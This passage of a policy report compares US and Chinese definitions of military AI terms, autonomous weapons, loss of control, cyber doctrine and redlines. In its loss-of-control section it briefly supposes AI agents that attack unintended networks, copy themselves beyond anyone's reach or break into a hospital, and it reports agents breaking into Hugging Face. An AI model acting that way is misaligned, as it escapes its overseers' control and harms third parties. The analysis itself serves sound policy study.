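Some entries reveal differences in how the two armed forces work. The American glossary defines a decision point as a point in time and space at which a commander expects to make a key decision. The Chinese authors had no exact equivalent and offered "decision-making", in which a commander receives an order, works out what the superior intends, judges the situation and decides what the troops will do. An American who asks about the "decision points" in a Chinese operation may therefore get a description of a process instead of a list of moments when someone could stop the operation.

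The glossaries also differ on "transparency". Both connect it with giving people information about how an AI system works, but Tsinghua's adds that transparency must not harm national interests. A state could use this qualification to justify refusing to explain almost any military system.

An outsider may also miss where a definition comes from. Under the American definition, a catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20 per cent of a nation's population or immediately make half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. The footnote cites *How Much Is Enough?*, a book by Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith about Pentagon planning under Robert McNamara. McNamara's planners used similar proportions to decide how much damage the United States had to be able to inflict to deter a Soviet attack. A cyberattack that disabled half of a country's infrastructure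 for one day would meet the American definition, because the infrastructure does not have to be unusable permanently. The definition of existential risk applies the same thresholds to the whole world, although many AI researchers reserve that term for human extinction or something close to it.

### Classifying a loitering munition

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Suppose an operator launches one to search for enemy air-defence radars. It recognises a radar by its signal and attacks without the operator's approval, but the operator can watch it and call it back.

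The American glossary uses the Pentagon directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, which is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition explicitly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so a munition that selects and engages targets on its own is autonomous even if an operator can recall it. It would not be autonomous if the operator had to choose each target.

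China's 2022 working paper, which the Tsinghua glossary quotes, divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. To count as unacceptable, a weapon must have at least five traits at once. The table applies these traits to the munition, first with a working radio link and then with a jammed one.

| Trait of an "unacceptable" weapon | Link works | Link jammed |
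|---|---|---|
| Lethal: it carries enough to cause death | Yes | Yes |
| Fully autonomous: no human intervention or control during the entire mission | No | Arguably |
| Irreversible: no means of stopping it once activated | No | Arguably |
| Indiscriminate: it kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No | No |
| Self-evolving: it learns and expands its functions beyond human prediction | No | No |

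The munition is not "unacceptable" in either case, because it attacks only radars and does not learn. Whether it is "acceptable" depends on the link, because acceptable weapons must always remain under human control, allow people to intervene at any time and comply with the laws of war. With a working link, the munition may qualify, although a strict reader could object that nobody can recall it in the last second of its dive. With a jammed link, people cannot intervene, so it belongs to neither category. Its designers could reduce the problem by making it abandon the attack whenever it loses contact.

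The American label does not forbid the munition either. The Pentagon requires only that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over its use. If the two presidents promised to give up "autonomous weapons" without defining them, an American officer would conclude that the promise covered this munition, while a Chinese officer could conclude that it covered only weapons with all five traits. Few armed forces would want such weapons anyway, since a weapon that kills indiscriminately and cannot be stopped also endangers its owner. Under those readings, the United States would have given up much more than China, and each could accuse the other of bad faith.

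### Meaningful human control

The Tsinghua authors say "meaningful human control" is "not an official military term" in China and comes from scholars. They understand it to mean that people confirm an autonomous weapon's actions at critical points, such as when it verifies a target and before it strikes.

The American glossary lists three components of meaningful human control, taken from a 2015 paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that the attack is lawful. Third, the designers have tested the weapon and the operators have had proper training, so that control is effective in practice.

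An American commander could argue that the loitering munition meets all three conditions at launch, because the commander knows what it will look for, where and for how long, and that no civilians are nearby. On the Tsinghua scholars' reading, the munition fails unless someone confirms the radar before the strike. Their idea of human control is therefore stricter here than the American one, even though China's official category of unacceptable weapons is very narrow. An American negotiator who read only the scholars' definition might expect Beijing to accept a strict rule on human approval, and would have to ask Chinese officials whether they share that definition.

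Another Tsinghua entry leaves unclear how much the person who confirms a strike would do. In its "chain of decision", the AI system itself verifies a target's identity and confirms that the laws of war permit an attack on it. The operator might check this finding against other evidence, or might simply press a button because the system has cleared the target. The definitions don't rule out the second possibility, so the teams would have to explore it with cases.

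### Loss of control

The American definition of loss of control covers situations in which humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system. Possible causes include misalignment (the system's aims differ from what people intended) and the system's ability to deceive, improve itself or copy itself. Li's definition also covers any failure of a system to operate in line with the objectives humans intended, whether or not anyone can still stop it. His entry even includes a failure to keep extremists from using AI to acquire knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons.

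| Case | American definition | Chinese definition |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent attacks the wrong network, and its operators promptly stop it | Control not lost | Control lost |
| An AI agent copies itself to outside computers, and nobody can stop it | Control lost | Control lost |
| A terrorist gets weapon designs from a model that its owner can switch off | Control not lost | Control over knowledge lost |

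The first case closely resembles the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. By Li's definition, this was a loss of control because OpenAI had not intended it. By the American definition, whether it was one depends on whether OpenAI's staff could have directed or overseen the agents at the time. If each government reported only what it called a loss of control, Beijing would report more incidents than Washington and might think Washington was hiding some.

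Li also suggests using two tests from international law to decide whether a state is responsible for what an AI system does. Courts have applied these tests to armed groups. A state has "overall control" of a group if it finances, trains or equips it and also helps to organise or plan its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state directly ordered the particular act.

Suppose a company builds an agent, plans its work and tells it to test the company's own defences, but the agent breaks into a hospital. The company had overall control of the agent but not effective control of the break-in. This distinction would help governments argue about who should be held responsible for the damage. It is less helpful in an emergency, when the victim needs to know whether anyone can stop the agent.

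### Information security and cybersecurity

Some mismatches long predate the AI glossaries. American and European officials generally use "cybersecurity" to mean protecting computers, networks and data from intrusion and damage. Russian and Chinese officials prefer "information security", which also covers the effect of information on people. Both countries belong to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which in a 2009 agreement listed the spread of information harmful to other states' political, economic and cultural life as a threat to information security.

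If a foreign group posts genuine documents about corruption among Chinese officials, Beijing may regard this as an attack on its information security, even though it damages no computer. Washington may regard it as free speech. Western governments have resisted the broader term "information security" because they fear that a treaty based on it would legitimise censorship. Russian and Chinese officials suspect that the narrower term "cybersecurity" leaves Western countries free to stir up unrest.

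Diplomats have avoided the choice by writing about "information and communications technologies". A 2013 agreement between Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin referred to threats to these technologies and threats in their use. The Russian side could take "use" to include hostile propaganda, while the American side could think of malicious software. This wording allowed practical work to begin but did not establish what either country would treat as an attack.

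AI makes the difference between information security and cybersecurity harder to ignore, because models can produce persuasive false material in large quantities. Chinese officials would clearly treat a fabricated video of a president announcing a war as an information security matter, but an American cybersecurity official might consider it outside their responsibilities unless an intruder had used a government network to distribute it.

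### *Weishe* and deterrence

Translators usually render the Chinese word *weishe* as "deterrence". In the Pentagon's usage, deterrence means preventing an action by convincing an opponent that it would lose too much by acting. The Chinese concept is broader. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook by China's Academy of Military Science that appeared in English in 2005, says *weishe* serves both to dissuade an opponent from doing something and to make the opponent do what it ought to do. Western strategists call the second function compellence, a term coined by Thomas Schelling.

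Suppose a Chinese officer describes a cyber unit as an instrument of *weishe*, and the interpreter says "deterrence". An American listener may conclude that China will not use the unit unless someone attacks China first. The officer may also have meant that China could briefly black out a port to make American ships leave the area. The American would call that coercion, and perhaps an armed attack.

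A Chinese listener may likewise misunderstand American "deterrence" as a plan to force China to change its behaviour. A parallel glossary could help by giving prevention and compulsion separate entries. Each side could then say which of the two a given weapon is for.

### Strategic stability at the May 2026 summit

The American glossary defines strategic stability as an impermanent condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to start using military force against the other. This definition is broader than the Cold War idea, which concerned nuclear first strikes, but it is still about the balance of military incentives.

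When Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments applied the phrase "strategic stability" to their whole relationship. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) reported an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". The fact sheet was mostly about trade and did not define the phrase. The Chinese readout, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), gave stability four parts: cooperation as the mainstay, competition "within proper limits", manageable differences and "expectable peace". In the same conversation, Xi called Taiwan the most important issue in the relationship and warned that mishandling it could lead to conflict, but the American fact sheet did not mention Taiwan.

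Even the official English translation of the Chinese explanation varied. When Foreign Minister Wang Yi described the four parts to reporters the next day, Xinhua's *China's top diplomat expounds on new vision of China-U.S. relations* (2026) translated two of them as "moderate competition" and "promises of peace". Unlike an expectation, a promise commits the person who makes it, so an American official would need to see the Chinese wording.

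Liu compared the two accounts for the Council on Foreign Relations in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*. She found that Wang had also tied stability to respect for China's "core interests" and for the three joint communiqués that underlie the two countries' relations. She concluded that "Washington wants economic calm; Beijing wants political caution."

The two meanings could conflict over an American arms sale to Taiwan. The sale might strengthen stability under the American glossary's definition by making an invasion less attractive, but under the Chinese definition it would violate a core interest and so undermine stability. Each government could then claim to be upholding the phrase they had agreed on.

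### "SI" in Washington and "AI" in Beijing

In September 2026, the US and Chinese governments used different names for the technology they planned to discuss. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to use the new term, which Trump prefers. The Chinese list of results, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), refers instead to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents".

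When reporters asked about the discrepancy, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China respected the American side's choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The spokesperson did not say that China had adopted the term, and suggested the parties could seek consensus as the technology developed.

The two names seem to refer to the same talks, since the announcements otherwise match closely. But specialists have long used "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people. An official who took "SI incident" in that sense might think an accident with an ordinary military AI system did not count. The missing definition of "incident" is a bigger problem. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what kind of event would justify using the channel, and the Chinese list did not specify this either.

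### How glossaries fail

Two governments can agree on a term and still disagree about what it means. At the May summit, for example, Trump accepted Beijing's framework, which the Carnegie Endowment considered significant even though the two sides probably interpret it differently. Trump and Xi may have found the ambiguity useful because it let each of them announce a success. Such ambiguity does little harm in a general statement about good relations, but it would be dangerous in a redline, because one side may cross a boundary that it does not know exists.

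The two sides can also read an agreed glossary differently. In 2011, Russian and American experts defined cybersecurity as the ability of cyberspace to resist threats, respond to them and recover. An American may take "threats" to mean intrusions and malicious code, while a Russian may include hostile political messages as well.

Governments can also shape definitions to their advantage. A country that wants to keep most of its autonomous weapons has a reason to define the forbidden ones narrowly, as China's five traits do. The Pentagon's standard of "appropriate" human judgment also leaves American commanders plenty of freedom. *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025) describes the definition of AI risk as a new field of international competition, in which countries and companies promote accounts that suit their own interests. Dong nevertheless thought it more useful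 to treat this competition as part of learning about an uncertain technology than as an obstacle to governing it. That is reasonable for a parallel glossary, because a self-serving definition at least shows what its author wants to protect, but such a definition is a poor basis for a common rule.

Glossaries can become outdated as technology changes. The August 2024 glossaries covered robot swarms and several kinds of drone, but neither had an entry for AI agents, which caused the most prominent incidents of 2026. They also lacked entries for "cyberattack" and "cyber weapon". Li's definition of loss of control, which appeared sixteen months after the first glossaries, does discuss agents. That was quick compared with the five powers' nuclear glossary, but slow compared with the development of AI. Definitions based on what a system does, such as selecting a target without an operator, tend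 to last longer than those based on how engineers build it, such as the Tsinghua glossary's description of deep learning, which refers partly to the number of layers in a neural network.

The AI glossaries also have no official standing. Brookings states that none of its definitions is authoritative and that official policy will supersede them. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps pay for the dialogue, said in the webinar that progress towards human control of nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary". This is doubtful, because the United States had adopted the principle of human control before the glossaries appeared.

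A Chinese duty officer who receives an American warning will probably interpret it using the Chinese military's dictionary, even if scholars at Tsinghua have defined the terms differently. The governments could give a few definitions real force by writing them into the rules of the incident channel, starting with the definition of "incident".

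## Explaining doctrine without revealing capabilities

Two governments may agree on what a cyberattack is while neither knows when the other would carry one out. Each would want to ask who may order a cyber operation, what counts as an armed attack, when a cyberattack might draw a conventional or nuclear response, which decisions machines make, and how to tell spying from preparation for war. A delegation can answer these questions without describing a weapon.

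Published doctrine only partly answers a rival's questions. In March 2026, the White House released a national cyber strategy that it said was meant for adversaries as well as for Americans and their allies (White House, 2026). The administration promised not to confine its responses to the cyber realm, but TechRadar's *American power will finally stand up in cyberspace* noted that it was unclear whether this meant sanctions or military force. According to *Beyond Defence*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, the document is less specific than the strategy from Trump's first term.

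Specialists in allied countries disagreed about whether the policy was new. The Strategist's *Washington’s 2026 cyber strategy normalises offensive operations* treated it as a development of what Cyber Command had done since 2018. RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?*, from a London think tank, called the policy's emphasis on disrupting adversaries before they act a major departure. A Chinese officer could not settle the question by reading the document, but could ask an American officer about it.

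### Who may order a cyber operation

A government that finds foreign software in its network wants to know what level of official approved the operation. The intrusion is much stronger evidence of national policy if only a head of state may approve such operations than if a colonel may.

The United States has moved many decisions about cyber operations out of the White House. A 2012 directive from Barack Obama required the president's approval for operations likely to have significant consequences. In 2018, Donald Trump gave the defence secretary more freedom to approve them. Congress also classed secret military cyber operations as a "traditional military activity", which exempted them from the rules for covert action. *Pentagon cyber chief* (Otto, 2026) reports that Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's head of cyber policy, traced the department's current posture to that year. The Pentagon also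 adopted "defend forward" in 2018, which Defense One (2026) describes as confronting threats closer to their source. This can mean entering foreign networks before an attack has begun.

Private companies make doctrine harder to explain. *As warfare becomes engineering, the era of the digital mercenary dawns* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House authorised cyber firms to strike foreign targets. A Chinese victim of such a strike would need to know whether the firm had acted on government orders, under a general permission or on its own.

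Beijing and Moscow have published less about who approves cyber operations. In 2024, China put its military Cyberspace Force directly under the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The Ministry of State Security also runs hacking operations, often through contractors. In Russia, both military intelligence and civilian agencies run such operations. Each government could tell a rival who would have to approve an attack on a power grid without admitting that it had planned one.

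### What counts as an armed attack

The UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence after an armed attack. The United States, China and Russia all accept that the Charter applies to cyberspace, but they disagree about how.

Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2012 that the United States would probably regard a cyber operation as a use of force if it directly caused death, injury or significant destruction. One of his examples was triggering a meltdown at a nuclear plant. The United States also holds that any illegal use of force may justify self-defence, whereas most governments reserve that right for the gravest cases. France's armed forces ministry said in 2019 that considerable economic damage might be enough for a cyber operation to count as an armed attack. France could therefore treat an operation that wiped out bank records without hurting anyone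 as an armed attack, while the United States might not.

In a 2021 position paper, China's foreign ministry urged caution in applying the laws of war to cyberspace and said that states should never recognise cyber war as lawful. Chinese officials fear that detailed rules for cyber war would legitimise it. American officials reply that without such rules, nothing would protect hospitals in a cyber conflict. China's position makes it awkward for its delegates to name a threshold for armed attack, but they could still describe which effects of a cyber attack China would answer with force.

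Russia argues that existing law leaves too much unsettled and wants a new treaty. Its officers also think about the subject more broadly, using "information confrontation" for a contest that continues in peace and war and combines attacks on networks with efforts to influence people. In 2011, the Russian Defence Ministry defined information war to include mass psychological influence intended to destabilise a state. American commanders also expect constant cyber operations in peacetime, but an American delegate would need to ask whether Russia might respond to a foreign broadcast as it would to a network intrusion.

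Washington's commitment to its own position is also uncertain. Earlier American strategies relied on a framework of shared norms, and a Just Security article suggests that the 2026 strategy moves away from it. Chinese and Russian delegates could reasonably ask whether Koh's account still represents the American position.

### When a cyberattack might draw a nuclear response

Russia's nuclear doctrine, which Vladimir Putin approved in November 2024, allows nuclear use if enemy action against critical facilities would disrupt the response of Russia's nuclear forces. The text neither mentions nor excludes cyber operations. Similarly, the Pentagon's 2018 nuclear review listed attacks on nuclear command and control among the non-nuclear attacks that might draw a nuclear response. The 2022 review referred more vaguely to a narrow range of strategic attacks.

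China promises never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances, and repeated the promise in a November 2025 white paper on arms control. Taken literally, the promise rules out a nuclear response to any cyberattack. But the Pentagon told Congress in 2024 that China would probably consider a nuclear strike if a non-nuclear attack threatened the survival of its nuclear forces or their command system.

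American officials have a reason to keep their threshold for retaliation vague, because an enemy that knew the exact threshold could safely attack just below it. But vagueness deters only an enemy that recognises the danger, and one spying on a network that also carries nuclear orders may not recognise it. A government can warn rivals away from such networks in general terms without saying how it would respond.

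### Which decisions machines make

In a joint statement, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American commitment of 2022 goes further, because it requires human involvement in all actions critical to "informing" that decision as well as carrying it out. Suppose an AI system sorts radar signals and flags the ones it classifies as missiles. An officer still decides whether to launch, but relies on the system's classification. The American wording arguably covers this system, while the joint statement may not.

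Chinese scholars say openly that AI will enter nuclear systems. In the Tsinghua collection (Xiao and colleagues), Sun Chenghao calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic, and Qi Haotian describes AI as already embedded at many points between people and machines. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang (2025) therefore wants the two governments to compare what they mean by human control and how they maintain it. He also reports that some Chinese experts see the no-first-use promise as a safeguard, because a country that does not plan to fire first has less need to decide within minutes.

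Russia has not joined the American and Chinese statement. It inherited a Soviet system, Perimeter, that was reportedly designed to pass on a launch order if an attack killed the leadership. An obvious question to ask Moscow would be how much of that system is automatic.

Chinese military writers expect conventional war to become "intelligentized", with AI used in sensing, command and weapons. Qi warns that such fighting could move too fast for commanders to control. In its position papers, China calls for human control of military AI but does not describe an approval procedure. The Pentagon has published a procedure that requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them.

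That procedure explicitly excludes autonomous cyber tools. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that a US Army task force has "mapped out" an entire cyber protection team made of AI agents, including network analysts. The team would be defensive, but American delegates should expect Chinese delegates to ask what such agents may do outside their own networks without human approval.

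### Spying and preparation for attack

An intruder uses much the same methods to read files on a network as to disable the network. China's Academy of Military Science acknowledged this in the 2013 edition of its strategy textbook, which described how quickly network reconnaissance can turn into attack.

Victims judge an intruder's purpose partly by which systems it chose to enter. In February 2024, American agencies concluded that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a future crisis, partly because its targets, such as water utilities, held few secrets worth stealing. China denied involvement. In October 2025, it accused the US National Security Agency of having attacked its National Time Service Center since 2022. The centre's signals keep communications, finance and power networks synchronised, so Chinese officials could conclude that the United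 States was also preparing to disrupt infrastructure.

"Defend forward" operations are easy to mistake for preparation for an attack for the same reason. Jiang reports that Chinese strategists also worry about "hunt forward" missions, in which American specialists search allies' networks for intruders. They connect these missions with "left of launch", the American effort to disable missiles before launch. Washington sees hunt forward as help for allies and left of launch as missile defence, but a Chinese officer may see both as steps towards disarming China.

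The two sides could tell each other which signs they treat as preparation for an attack, such as destructive code in a system with no intelligence value. But a rival that knows the signs can try to avoid them.

### When states reveal a hidden weapon

The American political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long use the term "clandestine capabilities" for forces that may stop working once an enemy knows about them. In the 1960s, for example, the US Navy secretly became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. After a spy ring told Moscow, the Soviet navy took countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover some of what they had lost. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) argues that such a capability deters nobody while it stays hidden. If its owner merely claims to have it, the enemy may not believe the claim, and if the owner demonstrates it, the enemy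 can counter it.

"Conceal or Reveal?" argues that a state is more willing to reveal a secret military capability when it has a substitute and expects its rival to respond slowly. Both conditions applied in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. The Reagan administration released intercepted radio calls to expose Soviet lies about the incident. The United States had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence forces were unlikely to overhaul their communications. Neither condition applied to CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme to interfere with Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear forces. Washington kept the programme secret because Moscow could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily.

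AI gives a state more reason to conceal an exploit because rivals can repair the flaw faster once they know about it, but it also makes each exploit less valuable because the state can replace it faster.

A state can sometimes show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s, the United States let Moscow learn that American stealth aircraft were real while apparently feeding it false technical details. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends this kind of partial disclosure, and adds that forces may use a weapon badly if total secrecy keeps them from practising with it. Partial disclosure is harder with cyber weapons, because the effect alone may show a defender where to look. David Allison and Stephen Herzog also warn in *Correspondence* (2020) that revealing a capability can help its technology spread.

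Secrecy also limits what delegates can honestly say. Green and Long point out that very few American officials know about all of their own country's secret programmes. A diplomat may sincerely deny that a weapon exists when another department has already built it.

### What a statement costs

Suppose State A has found a flaw that would let it switch off State B's air-defence radars. The flaw would be worth 100 points to A in a war. A also gains 40 points if B believes what A tells it and behaves more cautiously. The probabilities below are invented.

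| What A does | Chance B believes A | Chance B repairs the flaw | A's expected gain | A's expected loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that it would treat any intrusion into its missile-warning network as preparation for nuclear attack | 30% | 0% | 12 | 0 | +12 |
| Claims that it can disrupt B's air defences | 10% | 5% | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Adds that it would use the radars' maintenance software | 60% | 70% | 24 | 70 | −46 |
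| Switches off a radar as a demonstration | 100% | 100% | 40 | 100 | −60 |

The warning in the first row concerns A's intentions, and B learns nothing about the flaw from it. A still takes a small risk that the table leaves out, because it will look weak if B intrudes and it does nothing. The other three rows concern a capability, and A loses more the more convincing it makes its claim.

Green and Long's two conditions can reverse the result. If A has another method that is nearly as good, losing this one might take away only 20 points instead of 100, and the demonstration would bring a net gain of 20. If the method is unique but B has only a 30 per cent chance of repairing its radars before a war, the expected loss is 30 points and the net gain is 10.

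### When openness is itself dangerous

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) shows that cheating alone does not explain why arms control is rare. In its model, one state might arm and another might monitor it. If monitoring revealed only whether the first state was arming, the two could always find a deal that suited both, however tempting it was to cheat, because enough inspection would expose any cheating.

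In reality, inspectors see other things too. Monitoring must therefore be good enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If a deal needs inspections with at least a 60 per cent chance of catching a violation, but anything above 40 per cent leaves the inspected state dangerously exposed, no level of inspection can meet both requirements.

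Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. Saddam Hussein had ended his banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded him, and the United States was trying to overthrow him, so an inspection thorough enough to prove he had disarmed could also have helped the United States kill him. American officials mostly took his obstruction as proof that he was still violating the ban.

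Better inspection methods can sometimes allow rivals to verify compliance without revealing sensitive capabilities. In the early 1980s, Washington wanted inspectors to go anywhere at any time to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not safely accept the same inspections itself. The 1987 treaty worked partly because American negotiators had devised a sensor for a missile factory's exit. It could detect banned missiles without revealing how the permitted ones were built.

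Such a sensor is hard to imagine for cyber weapons, which Coe and Vaynman expect to be harder to limit than warships. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that monitoring exposes more secrets when a technology is used throughout both a country's economy and its armed forces, as AI increasingly is. Coe and Vaynman's basic model has no false alarms, but they note that frequent ones would make a deal harder to sustain, since an innocent state could be punished. In cyberspace, a third party can cause a false alarm by planting evidence.

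Governments can explain their doctrine without revealing their capabilities, as long as none of them asks for proof. If Washington wanted to confirm that Chinese officers check every warning from an AI system, it would have to look inside command centres that also hold war plans.

### Whether anyone should believe published doctrine

Sceptics have good evidence for regarding published doctrine as propaganda. States reveal military information selectively to mislead rivals. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes how a state can provoke a competitor into spending money on defences against a weapon it only partly understands. Jensen's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* examines how China and Russia disclose advanced weapons to make rivals revise their estimates. China states that cyber war can never be lawful, yet it has a Cyberspace Force.

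But outsiders can compare a state's doctrine with its training, purchases and actions. If a country promises to absorb a nuclear attack before retaliating, its missiles should be able to survive one and its crews should practise waiting. China has been building silos and early-warning systems that would let it fire while enemy missiles were still in the air. Doing so would be consistent with its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, but it suggests that China no longer intends to rely on waiting out an attack before retaliating.

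American doctrine on combining cyber operations with conventional force matches what officials report. Rudd (2026), the head of Cyber Command, told senators about such combined operations in South America, the Middle East and the Indo-Pacific. The promise of more frequent operations is less certain to be kept. Sutton said demand for cyber operations "far exceeds the supply we have", and CFR's *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China, Iran* expresses doubt that Cyber Command can support a war and speed up separate campaigns against hackers at the same time. A rival that read only the strategy might overestimate what the United States is about to do.

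A government's conduct can also show that its doctrine permits more than it will do. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar near Armavir. Russia's nuclear doctrine already allowed a nuclear response to attacks that would disrupt its nuclear forces, but Moscow did not use nuclear weapons. Damage to one radar may not have met that condition, or Russian leaders may have treated a nuclear response as an option rather than a commitment.

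All three checks work less well for cyber forces than for missiles, because governments hide training and purchases, and even conduct can be ambiguous. When American forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, Trump attributed the power cuts to a cyberattack, but experts told CyberScoop that the physical strikes could have caused them. The most reliable evidence is often in the victim's own network, where engineers can see which systems an intruder entered and what it left behind. If China says that it is only spying on American utilities, American engineers can look for code whose only use is sabotage.

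## Setting redlines for cyber operations

A government that finds a rival's sabotage code in its power grid can object more convincingly if it has already said it would not tolerate such code. Keith Alexander made a similar point to the Senate soon after he retired as head of US Cyber Command. He worried that the United States had no threshold for responding to a cyberattack and might decide only afterwards that an attack "was unacceptable", according to World Politics Review's *U.S. Failure to Clarify Interests in Cyberspace Weakens Deterrence*.

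### The parts of a redline

*Thin Red Lines* (Guzansky, 2013) describes a redline as a prohibited act together with the retaliation an enemy can expect for it. A cyber redline also needs an audience and a way to tell when someone has crossed it. Suppose State A warns that it will impose sanctions on any government that shuts down computers in State A's hospitals. Copying patient records would not cross this line. The warning has to reach the rival's leader, the officers who choose targets, and perhaps criminals whom the rival shelters. State A must also be able to distinguish an attack from an ordinary fault and trace it to a government.

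Specialists disagree about how serious a cyber operation should have to be to cross a redline. Tennant, Nolan and House set the threshold at the point where international law would generally permit a response by force. Very few known cyber operations have come near that threshold, so a government that used it alone would have no redline against theft, ransomware or most sabotage. The Stimson Center (2025) recommends that states use laws, treaties and public policies to identify the actors, actions and thresholds that concern them. This approach allows lighter penalties, such as sanctions, for less serious acts.

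Robinson, Diehl and Pack (2014), in *Crossing the Red Line*, distinguish between threats meant to preserve the current situation and threats meant to change it. A rival can comply with the first kind, such as "Do not attack our pipelines," without anyone noticing. The second kind, such as "Arrest the hackers who attacked our pipeline," is harder to enforce because the rival has to give way in public.

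### How rivals get around a redline

The political scientist Dan Altman studies how states make gains without quite crossing a rival's redlines. In *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, Altman (2018) imagines an armed robber who wants a man's wallet. The robber could shoot the man and take it, threaten him until he hands it over, or grab it and bet that he will not fight to get it back. Altman calls the grab a fait accompli. Breaking into a network is similar, because the intruder takes access without asking and bets that the victim will do little about it.

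According to *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015), states have gained territory far more often by land grabs than by threats. Two thirds of the land grabs since 1918 targeted a grey area, such as an ambiguous border or an island between two countries. In Altman's theory, a redline is vulnerable if it is arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or unverifiable.

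A redline is arbitrary if acts just short of it do not differ meaningfully from acts just beyond it. If a state forbids cyberattacks that cause more than $100 million in damage, a rival can cause $90 million in one attack and $110 million in the next, and the state will struggle to explain why only the larger one deserves punishment. A redline is imprecise if the rival cannot tell where it is. In August 2012, Barack Obama warned Syria against moving or using "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons, which left it unclear whether a small attack would cross the line.

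A redline is incomplete if a rival can achieve the same end without crossing it. If a state forbids only attacks on power companies, for example, a rival can attack the firm that supplies their software. A redline is unverifiable if the victim cannot show that someone crossed it, or who did. Russia exploited this weakness in 2014 by sending soldiers without insignia into Crimea, and hackers can hide their nationality more easily than soldiers can.

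A South Asian Voices review of Altman's work objects that his theory assumes states are reluctant to use force first. In 1999, Pakistani troops occupied positions on the Indian side of Kashmir without a fight. India attacked as soon as it discovered them, and Pakistan gave up its gains. But states have rarely answered a cyber intrusion with force, so Altman's theory probably applies better to computer networks than to Kashmir.

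Altman calls a clear declaration "no panacea" and often prefers a tripwire, such as the small Western garrison in West Berlin. The garrison could not have defeated the Soviet army, but an attack on it would have made it very hard for Western governments to stay out of the war. Cyberspace has no good equivalent. A defender can plant decoy files that no honest user would open, which makes an intruder easier to detect but does not commit anyone to respond.

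### Making the threat believable

A rival knows that governments may bluff, so a redline needs something to back it up. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes between tying hands and sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands by taking a position they would be punished for abandoning, usually by voters. They sink costs by spending money up front, such as on mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although the risk of war is greater.

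Secrecy makes both methods weaker in cyberspace. Voters can't punish a president for ignoring an intrusion they have never heard of. A state can sink costs by building a large cyber force, but its rival will see little of it. Sanctions are easier to see, and they also hurt the country that imposes them.

A public redline is the hardest for a leader to back away from, and it reaches officers and companies as well as the rival's leader. But it can make compliance look like surrender. Altman and Powers (2022) warn in *When Redlines Fail* that an adversary can ignore a public redline, though they do not recommend giving up redlines altogether. A private warning lets a rival comply quietly and may also be more persuasive. In a 2019 study of documents from the Berlin crisis that began in 1958, Azusa Katagiri and Eric Min found that private communications affected perceptions more often than public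 statements did.

A state can convincingly show where its redline is by responding when a rival crosses it, but it has to suffer the act first, and the rival may misunderstand what provoked the punishment.

A government that does not want to carry out a threat can sometimes still use it to bargain, if it moves quickly. Obama did not bomb Syria after a sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, but while a strike still seemed possible, Syria accepted a US-Russian plan to remove its declared chemical weapons. The bargain only partly succeeded, because Syria kept some chemical weapons and later carried out more chemical attacks. A government that has just traced an intrusion could similarly offer to withhold sanctions if the intruder leaves the network.

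### Precision and ambiguity in numbers

Suppose an attacker would gain 10 points from an intrusion and lose 40 if punished. The victim can identify the attacker half the time and, once it has, is 80 per cent likely to respond. The attacker's expected loss is 0.5 × 0.8 × 40, or 16 points, which is more than it would gain, so it stays out.

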